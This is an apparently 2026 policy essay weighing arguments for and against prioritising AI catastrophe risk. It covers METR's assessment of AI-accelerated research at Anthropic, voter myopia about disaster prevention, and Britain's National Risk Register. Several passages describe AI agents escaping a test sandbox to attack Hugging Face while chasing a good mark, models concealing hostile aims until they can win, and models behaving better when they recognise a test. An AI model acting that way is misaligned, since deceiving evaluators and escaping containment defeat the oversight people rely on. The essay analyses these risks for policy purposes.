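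The claim that nations must sign now therefore depends heavily on whether leaders can expect a clear warning. If they can, they could negotiate the treaty, work out how to verify it and wait to bring it into force. Barrett and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a powerful misaligned system would hide its aims until it was confident of winning. They point to evidence that today's models have some awareness of their situation, and to the obvious disadvantage of revealing a hostile aim too early. But a weaker system might try to hide its aims and fail. If AI improves gradually, developers may catch several such systems before they build one that can deceive them. They may not get that chance if AI improves suddenly, or if they correct only the deception they notice.

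Regulators sometimes approve dangerous machines that nobody has built yet, drawing on earlier designs, component tests and well-established theory. With superintelligence, reviewers can judge the quality of the reasoning but can't check the answer against experience. Heads of government usually rely on specialists in such cases, but Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody has expertise in a kind of system that does not exist.

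They suggest that leaders approach decisions like this one through gradual development or deployment, so that they learn something from each step. Yudkowsky and Soares's strong reply is that people can learn from failures only if they survive them. A government that prefers gradual steps should therefore decide before each one what result would make it stop, and make sure it could still stop if it saw that result.

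## The case against making unlikely catastrophes a priority

People who advise a head of government not to make AI catastrophes a priority may be claiming that the risk is negligible, that it is real but can wait, or that it deserves priority but the proposed measures, such as a halt or a licensing system, are wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence, because showing that a halt would fail, for example, does not show that the risk is negligible.

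*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the risk is real but that addressing it can wait. GZERO Media considers the risk of extinction close to negligible and advises its readers to keep saving for retirement, though it expects smaller crises and wants regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust every estimate of extinction risk but want governments to build defences now, so they mainly object to the proposed remedy. Bloomberg's editors also object mainly to the remedy, in an October 2026 editorial that The Korea Times published as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. Donald Trump is harder to place. He objected to a remedy when he rejected a slowdown because China might take the lead. But he also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is true only if the winner can control what it has built, so he fits best among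 those who treat the risk as negligible.

### Present harms first

A cabinet can discuss only so many subjects, and a research agency can fund only so many projects. Brookings argues that because a catastrophe is unlikely soon, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited time on more urgent AI risks. It does not dispute how bad a catastrophe would be. It accepts that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, that building generally intelligent systems without a solution would be "extremely risky", and that governments must eventually face the problem.

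The case for waiting rests on a forecast. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that AI progress had slowed, citing a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. It also considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, possibly in a runaway process. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time.

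More recent evidence counts against that premise. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, one of the groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, in which case Anthropic would have improved its models at only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

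These figures are uncertain. The benchmark index behind them is Anthropic's own and covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Even so, AI systems were clearly doing a good deal of AI research by late 2026, though mostly as assistants to people.

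Faster research need not become a runaway process. Narayanan points out that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an explosion. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

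A simplified model shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose each improvement in AI enables another *r* times as large. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. If the loop has a fifth of the strength needed for unlimited growth, *r* is 0.2, and one unit of progress leads to only 1.25 units in total as the gains fade. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Naam admits that he could be wrong. He was writing in September, and one of his arguments, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), was that no acceleration was visible. METR's finding undermines that argument for at least one company.

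A leader can doubt that there is plenty of time without expecting an explosion. Suppose a minister believed that dangerous systems were ten years of progress away at the old pace. At twice that pace, they would be five years away. If the pace started there and doubled every year, developers would make two years' worth of progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, reaching the danger point after two and a half years. Waiting is safe only if the government can prepare in less time than that, and laboratories, laws and treaties all take time.

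Brookings has a stronger point about scarcity, because an hour spent on loss of control can't be spent on something else. But a government that devotes a thousand hours a year to hospitals and none to loss of control would give up little by moving ten of them. The two subjects also overlap, since Brookings expects that work on misalignment in today's models may help with the more distant problem. Its argument is therefore a good reason not to make AI catastrophe the government's main priority, but a weak reason not to start working on it. The argument would regain some strength if later assessments found the acceleration fading, and would lose most of what remains if a company's AI systems designed and trained a successor without human direction.

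METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to both sides. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. A new AI method can appear suddenly, but companies must then build products with it, and customers must learn to use those products and reorganise their work. These steps can happen only as fast as people and institutions can change.

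New technologies can be slow to spread. Electric power barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

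Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment. If an owner tells an over-literal robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They argue that the owner will switch it off long before anyone gives such a machine a more important job. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with more measurements. More measurements could not settle the risk of nuclear war, because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

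Besides these arguments about probability, they make one about policy. They oppose nonproliferation, which means using licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that if everybody depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect everybody. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

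The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for resilience in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers, and argued that a society that relies too heavily on anticipation will guard against the wrong things. Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from later writers, Marchant and Stevens.

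*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines extraordinary interventions as those that restrict an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. Governments could at least partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because bombs require enriched uranium. AI requires no equivalent material that governments could control, and open-weight models trail the best ones by only a few months. The American government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these controls, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

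If restrictions gain only a few months, it makes sense to use that time to strengthen hospitals and power grids. But slow diffusion protects people less than it first appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the sequel that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned system inside a laboratory doesn't have to wait either. In 2025 they wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a developer's own test, and caution among hospitals and factories would not have stopped them.

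Resilience helps much more with a failed power grid than with extinction, which would leave nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures that spread power and encourage competition, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

In his keynote at a 2026 machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan has since defended the whole framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also regards a closed loop of AI building AI as a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. A minister who accepts his argument therefore has a reason to watch AI laboratories closely, because a discontinuity would occur there. A system that passes its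 early tests, is given an important job and only then misbehaves would be evidence against his argument, while years of widespread use without such a case would support it.

### Vague scenarios and old panics

GZERO Media finds the story of how AI would destroy the world too vague. When pressed for specifics, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure. GZERO Media also recalls that scribes attacked early printing presses, that newspapers warned of radio's effects on children, and that television was supposed to rot people's brains. Both points are about the probability of extinction, not the smaller crises that GZERO Media considers certain to happen.

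A prediction can be vague and still be sound. A beginner, for example, can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves. Demanding more detail can even mislead, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as told. The chess comparison assumes that the AI would be far stronger than its opponents, which is one of the things sceptics dispute. Vagueness is also a practical problem, because officials can't guard against an attack that nobody can describe. That is a stronger reason to doubt a particular defence than to doubt that the danger exists.

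The history of panics is less reassuring than it looks. GZERO Media's list consists of alarms that now seem silly and leaves out warnings that people wrongly ignored, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. None of its examples was a prediction of human extinction. Every prediction of extinction so far has been wrong, but people could only ever observe such a record, because a correct prediction would leave nobody to observe it.

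Counting past false alarms also can't justify a very low probability. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has never happened in *n* trials and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). After 50 false alarms, the chance that the next alarm is real would still be 1 in 52, and it would take 998 false alarms to bring that down to 1 in 1,000. A sceptic may have other reasons for a much lower figure, but then the conclusion rests on those reasons rather than on false alarms such as the one over the printing press.

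Dan Williams makes a more careful case for doubt in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he sympathises with the sceptics. But he has found no decisive argument on their side, and he thinks their best arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will advance, not the direction. He also notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. These forecasters could still be right about AI's dangers, but a leader who relies on their low estimates of those dangers should know that they underestimated its progress in mathematics.

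For specialists to test these warnings, the people who issue them would have to set out their scenarios step by step. For example, if a scenario depends on a rogue AI agent buying the ingredients for a virus, officials can find out how many suppliers would sell to it.

### Who gains from the warnings

GZERO Media also questions the motives of the AI companies giving the warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending huge amounts of money, much of it borrowed, on data centres. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful makes it sound valuable, and one that is struggling to finance and build data centres has less to lose from a slowdown. Some also suspect that leading companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licensing would concentrate the market, whatever its supporters intend.

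This argument about motive can weaken a company's testimony, but it can't show that the danger is small. Suppose a company would be 90% likely to issue a warning if the danger were real and 80% likely if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a minister who initially put the chance of the danger being real at 1% should raise her estimate only to about 1.1% on hearing the warning. If the company would be equally likely to warn either way, her estimate should stay at 1%, and the company's self-interest alone gives her no reason to lower it.

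A minister who ignored everyone with a stake in AI would have to ignore many of the sceptics too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names Jensen Huang among the opponents of a slowdown, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers need. Brookings discloses that it receives money from Meta, an AI developer, and states that no donation influenced its commentary.

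She could instead look for evidence from people with less to gain. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. The redactions show that its independence has limits. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but the public still has to trust METR about much that it can't check.

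Bloomberg's editors report that Anthropic conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they might include this one whether or not they believed in it. The filing is therefore weaker evidence of concern than OpenAI's decision to give up revenue by withholding its latest model over safety concerns.

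The suspicion about rules is easier to check, because one can look at which companies a rule would burden. California's law applies only to developers of models that need enormous amounts of computation, so it mainly burdens the kind of company whose leaders issue the warnings. A rule that required every start-up to get a licence would deserve more suspicion.

### Faults with known fixes

In The Korea Times, Bloomberg's editors call the recent incidents unsettling but blame them more on poor oversight and engineering flaws than on mysterious new abilities. They recommend standard sandbox controls, which isolate software during testing, and continuous monitoring of how models behave. They add that hackers using AI have relied on familiar methods, only faster or more skilfully, and that newer models often do better than older ones on safety benchmarks. If they are right, the incidents are weak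 evidence of a coming catastrophe, and developers already have the tools to fix the problems that caused them.

This is a fair account of how the agents reached Hugging Face. A properly isolated test would have contained them, and better monitoring would have alerted OpenAI's staff. But many industrial accidents happen because a company didn't take precautions it knew about, so a known fix helps only if the company has enough incentive to use it. A sandbox also wouldn't have changed the agents' goal, which was to get a good mark rather than the result OpenAI wanted. A later system with the same fault might find a way out that the engineers had missed. Benchmarks are limited too, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

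Showing that the fixes work would take a great deal of testing. Suppose a developer repairs its sandbox and runs 3,000 independent tests without an escape. Using a statistical rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the escape rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it runs a million similar sessions a year, it could still have up to a thousand escapes. The result would also apply only to the models tested, and if METR is right about the pace of progress, better models will arrive sooner than they used to.

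The editors expect AI models to cause "further havoc" and consider risk-taking necessary for progress. Most people accept that trade-off for cars and medicines, where society can learn from its failures and carry on. The editors would have a strong case if, with only ordinary controls in place, escapes became rarer over the next few years as models grew more capable. A serious escape through controls that a developer had installed correctly would be much harder for them to explain.

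### The race with China

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to pace AI development, Trump immediately rejected the idea because it might hand America's lead to China. His vice-president, JD Vance, had argued similarly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. This is an objection to the remedy, and it can be correct even if the risk is large, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead and suffer the catastrophe anyway.

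An example with illustrative figures shows what the objection depends on. Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 20 units and the other loses 20. The chance of a catastrophe that harms both is 1% if neither races, and each country that races adds two percentage points. The table shows the expected result for the United States with a smaller and a larger catastrophe. China's results are the same with the roles reversed.

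| What the countries do | Catastrophe costs each country 500 | Catastrophe costs each country 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −5 | −20 |
| Only the United States races | 5 | −40 |
| Only China races | −35 | −80 |
| Both race | −25 | −100 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 500 units, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. China is in the same position, so both race and each ends up at −25, when each could have had −5 by agreeing to hold back. If the loss is 2,000, the United States does better by holding back even if China races. The two choices are equal at 1,000, where the added risk of two percentage points is an expected loss of 20 units, the same as the gain from racing. Trump's argument therefore depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Where it justifies racing, it also implies that a reliable agreement to hold back would be better.

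One could object that the example treats both racers as equally dangerous. If American companies were much more careful than Chinese ones, losing the lead might raise the risk, and holding back could be reckless. That would be a good reason to keep the lead, but American companies would also have to give up some of it to be careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a race will lead countries to neglect AI safety. They argue that accidents mostly harm the country where they happen, which is why governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. They also note that American state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 despite the talk of a race. The comparison with power stations fits systems whose failures stay local, such as a badly designed hospital system, better than it fits agents that can attack a company anywhere in the world.

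An agreement with China would be hard to reach. GZERO Media sees little room for one because Beijing's fears about AI concern threats to Communist Party rule and foreign espionage more than doomsday. Amodei, whose proposal covered both countries, acknowledged the difficulty. To judge Trump's objection, a president would need to know how long the American lead is, how many weeks of delay each safety measure would cause, and whether either side could detect the other cheating. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the lead in access to dangerous capabilities is only a few months. If they are right, a year's halt would forfeit it, but a requirement to report incidents would hardly affect it.

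### Measures the sceptics accept

Several of these critics want governments to act now, and much of what they want would also help against loss of control.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Bloomberg's editors |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers report harmful events | Congress requires confidential disclosure |
| Audits | Common ground with those who fear catastrophe | Independent outside audits |
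| Cyber defence | AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools and power grids | Stronger critical infrastructure and faster repairs |
| Research | More funding for work on AI risks | More funding for alignment and for understanding how models work |
| Testing | Evaluation before release, if it gives defenders time to prepare | Government capacity to test high-risk models |

Narayanan and Kapoor would also protect whistleblowers, and classify most of these measures as "no regret" policies because they should help however AI develops. Bloomberg's editors want Congress to clarify when developers are liable for harm. GZERO Media goes further and proposes an independent international body to deal with AI's systemic risks as central banks do with financial ones. Brookings, which would leave the danger for later, still wants research on misalignment to continue.

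A prime minister could therefore adopt most of the list without deciding who is right about extinction. The remaining disputes concern licences, open-weight models and slowdowns, where the drawbacks are greater and a mistake about the risk matters more. But agreement has produced little action. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal measures even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, all of which both camps support. The controls and audits that AI executives accepted at the White House are voluntary.

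## Why governments underprepare for unlikely disasters

Governments have been slow to adopt even the AI precautions that sceptics support, but they are also slow to prepare for floods and epidemics, which nobody doubts will come. Political scientists have mostly blamed voters for this. In Britain, the way officials rank national risks has also shaped what the country prepares for.

### What voters reward

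The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, which covers the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. Healy and Malhotra compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending there over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake plans. They also allowed for each county's usual loyalties and for national swings, so that a safe Republican county or a booming economy would not distort the result.

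Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. They measured relief as the natural logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar, because a few counties received vastly more than the rest. Each extra unit on this scale added 0.454 percentage points to the party's vote share, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained about 0.77 points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

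Healy and Malhotra detected no votes won by spending on preparedness, but counties where the government had spent more on it in the previous two election cycles suffered less damage. They calculated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage in a single cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. At that rate, the $27,000 of relief spending that wins one vote would prevent roughly $400,000 of damage if spent on preparedness instead.

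The $7 figure is an average, and the next project might do less good than those already built. The standard error implies a 95% range from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low estimate is more than the dollar spent.

The estimate for relief has a different weakness, because presidents influence where the money goes. A county received about 1.8% more relief for every extra percentage point it had given the president's party at the last election. Healy and Malhotra adjust for the previous vote, but if officials also favoured places where the party was gaining ground for other reasons, the estimate would overstate relief's effect on votes.

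Spending followed this incentive. Relief rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Officials at the federal emergency agency told Healy and Malhotra that the shift was partly a reaction to critics who, after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California and Hurricane Andrew, had focused on the government's failure to help victims.

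### Why prevention earns so little credit

Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects won no votes, even when they were among the largest or when the government began and finished them within one term. Slow construction, which can give a later president the credit for a flood barrier, therefore doesn't seem to explain the lack of votes. Votes depended on who received the money, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes and relief spent on shared goods, such as clearing debris, did not. Preparedness usually consists of shared goods, and preparation for an AI catastrophe would too, since things like testing laboratories don't pay individuals directly.

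Voters also cannot see a disaster that a government has prevented. If a monitoring team stops a rogue AI agent within an hour, newspapers have little to report beyond a failed intrusion, and the opposition can ask why the team needs such a large budget.

Voters may also give prevention little support because they distrust governments and expect them to waste the money or spend it corruptly. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) cites studies that offer this explanation, including 2019 work by the political scientists Gailmard and Patty.

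Such distrust can be reasonable, and it does the most damage when the disaster is unlikely. Suppose voters think that 70% of ministers are honest and that a danger has a 10% chance of being real. An honest minister asks for money only if she knows the danger is real, while a dishonest one always asks, because he wants contracts for his friends. A request for money therefore lowers the voters' estimate of the chance that a minister is honest from 70% to (0.7 × 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), or about 19%, even if the minister is honest. If the voters had thought the danger had a 50% chance of being real, the estimate would fall only to about 54%. After a flood, everyone can see the need, so honest and dishonest ministers both send relief and the estimate stays at 70%.

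A minister in this position needs the danger confirmed by someone voters trust. This is one reason to have AI systems tested by a body that doesn't benefit from the budget it recommends.

### What voters say they want

Gilens and colleagues dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, asking about natural disasters and epidemics. In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention first, while 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government chose prevention.

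People in surveys often express opinions they have never thought about, so Gilens and colleagues tested how firm these opinions were. They gave respondents nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among those who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sets. Support for putting relief first averaged 0.61 among those who had read only the arguments for relief and 0.55 among those who had read both. Respondents also favoured imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention, and few found the risk of corruption a compelling reason to prefer relief. That last result counts against the distrust explanation, at least for ordinary disasters.

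Healy and Malhotra measured votes, while Gilens and colleagues measured opinions, so people could want prevention and still not vote for it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this happens because voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. They also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. This fits their explanation, because voters learn about the proposal from the ballot paper, just as respondents learn about it from a survey.

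Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that American state legislators typically think their constituents care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Gilens and colleagues report that the same research found people wanted their states to spend about six times the current amount on both preparedness and relief. A legislator who believes that prevention wins no votes won't advertise it, so voters won't hear about it and won't reward it.

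These surveys covered weather and disease, and opinion on AI could differ. Gilens and colleagues note that support for particular preventive measures varies greatly even for the same threat, and that climate policy has split Americans along party lines. Someone may want the government to prevent an AI catastrophe but oppose a licensing system that raises prices or delays new medicines. A majority can also favour a policy for years but vote on other issues, such as taxes and hospitals. Polls on AI risk are therefore most useful to a leader when pollsters name a specific measure, tell people what they would give up for it, and ask whether it would change their vote.

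### Disasters that nobody has experienced

Voters are at least familiar with storms, whereas nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's observations, each covering one county before one election, a natural event had done at least $50,000 of damage in the previous three years.

The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener uses the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of risks too rare for people to have experienced. The phrase plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow. The herders can see the grass disappearing but struggle to agree on a limit, whereas people facing a very rare disaster may not notice that they have a problem.

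Politicians also learn the wrong lesson from experience with rare events. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, a leader who ignores it for eight years has a 92% chance of leaving office before it happens. Her successor will probably avoid it too, and after several such leaders, ignoring the danger will look like good judgement.

Elections make this worse because a leader can lose office only once. Suppose a president cares only about re-election and faces a disaster with a 0.4% chance of striking during his term. If it strikes when he is unprepared, he is certain to lose. If he has prepared, voters won't blame him. He will therefore prepare only if doing so lowers his chance of re-election by less than 0.4 percentage points. The death toll doesn't affect his decision, because he loses one election whether the disaster kills a thousand people or ten million, even though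 the second is ten thousand times worse for the country. He has no electoral reason to prepare for a disaster that would cause human extinction, because no election would follow it.

Few leaders are that cynical, and many care about their reputation or their grandchildren. But acting on that concern uses up political capital that a rival can save for more popular causes.

### How Britain scores its risks

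A civil service could in principle correct for all this, because officials don't stand for election. Britain has one of the more open systems for doing so. Officials compile a classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2026*, released on 14 July, lists 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios.

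For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The likelihood bands in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because malicious threats change faster. The yearly odds below follow from the bands if each year carries the same risk.

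| Likelihood score | Chance over the period | Yearly odds, non-malicious (five years) | Yearly odds, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 1 in 2,500 | under 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 98 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 39 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1 in 98 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 39 to 1 in 7 |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1 in 18 | over 1 in 7 |

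This scoring works well for comparing floods with heatwaves, but badly for extreme risks. The lowest likelihood band covers both a 1 in 3,000 chance and a one in a billion chance. The highest impact score is 5, "catastrophic", so human extinction would score the same as a national power cut. If two risks differ only beyond the ends of the scales, a minister who looks only at the scores can't tell which has the larger expected loss.

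The worst-case scenarios also leave out extremes. The guide describes them as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". A government document in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) adds that a scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and draw on suitable information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. An official writing a scenario for loss of control would have the attack on Hugging Face as a precedent, and would probably describe a somewhat larger version of it. That scenario would leave out the extreme outcomes that worried Weitzman.

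The rule makes sense because it stops one department from submitting its mildest scenario while another submits its most severe, and because no country could afford to prepare for the most extreme version of every danger.

### Which likelihood limits still apply

Some critics think the National Security Risk Assessment's method excludes AI catastrophes by design. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or whose likelihood is below 1 in 100,000 a year. They point out that some forecasts for AI are now well above that likelihood.

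The 2026 guide only partly supports this. It keeps the two-year period only for malicious acts, mentions no minimum of 1 in 100,000, and sets no lower limit for its lowest band. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2018 article and a 2021 House of Lords report, so they may be describing an older version of the method. The period has varied, since the UK Government's 2015 method used five years for every kind of risk. The classified assessment could still have a numerical minimum that the public guide omits.

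Even a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 a year would leave AI on the list of risks to consider. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is five times that cutoff. Their estimate would score 1 for likelihood, while Evan Hubinger's would score 4, the same as a pandemic.

A five-year horizon could matter more, because officials who believed that dangerous systems were eight years away could leave them out of the assessment, even if defences took eight years to build. Officials also have to choose between the two-year and five-year horizons. An attack on a company by AI agents acting without human instructions is neither terrorism nor an ordinary accident, and its score could depend on which horizon officials use.

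### AI as a chronic risk

AI is missing from the list of emergencies mainly because officials classify it as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. Acute risks are discrete events such as a fire or a terrorist attack, while chronic risks gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life of a nation. The UK Government's guide gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

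The division between acute and chronic risks is fairly new. According to Professional Security, a trade publication, officials limited the 2023 register to acute risks that need an emergency response. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reported that this edition was also the first to feature AI. The register described AI's effects as "spanning chronic and acute", but its examples, misinformation and lost economic competitiveness, both build up slowly. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) then assessed 26 long-term risks separately.

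Many of AI's effects fit the chronic category. For example, AI may change the job market over twenty years, and no emergency service could respond to that. But people could also lose control of an AI system over a weekend. Officials treat climate change as a chronic risk but still list heatwaves and floods as acute ones. They could do the same for AI, with a chronic entry for the technology and an acute one for an AI system that people can't stop.

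In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next register would include them. The government had therefore recognised the danger, but in a different document from the one it publishes for emergency planners, businesses and charities.

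The July 2026 edition added seven risks. They include cyberattacks on data centres and other data infrastructure, water systems and police systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, which links them to rapid advances in AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* notes that some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. Loss of control is not among the additions that the guide describes. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, had complained as an opposition MP in 2023 that AI was "barely mentioned" and had called for a committee of the National Security Council to track it.

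Officials can reasonably argue in their defence that the cause of an emergency often matters less than its consequences. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the assessment doesn't try to capture every risk and should help planners deal with consequences that many risks share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm, a foreign spy or an AI agent cut the supply. Departments must also show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen each acute risk they are responsible for.

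This approach works best when AI makes a familiar emergency worse, as when a criminal uses AI to attack a water company. It works less well when somebody has to stop the AI system itself. A generator keeps a hospital running, but officials still need to know which company's computers to shut down and whether the law allows it.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that a country can recognize a danger and still be unprepared for it. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had not overlooked the threat of a new respiratory disease. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, who draw partly on the Covid-19 Inquiry's 2024 report on preparedness, the response was ineffective because planners had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the virus.

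Planners had prepared for the right kind of disaster, but they wrongly assumed that only people who felt ill could spread the disease, so they lacked some of the tools they needed. A government can slow an epidemic by asking the sick to stay at home if only they are infectious. When healthy-looking people also spread the disease, it needs mass testing and contact tracing, which it cannot set up in a week.

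A plan for AI disasters could fail in the same way. Officials who prepared only for a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might assume that the agents run on a known company's computers and that the company can switch them off. Their plan would be of little use if the agents had copied themselves to rented computers in several countries.

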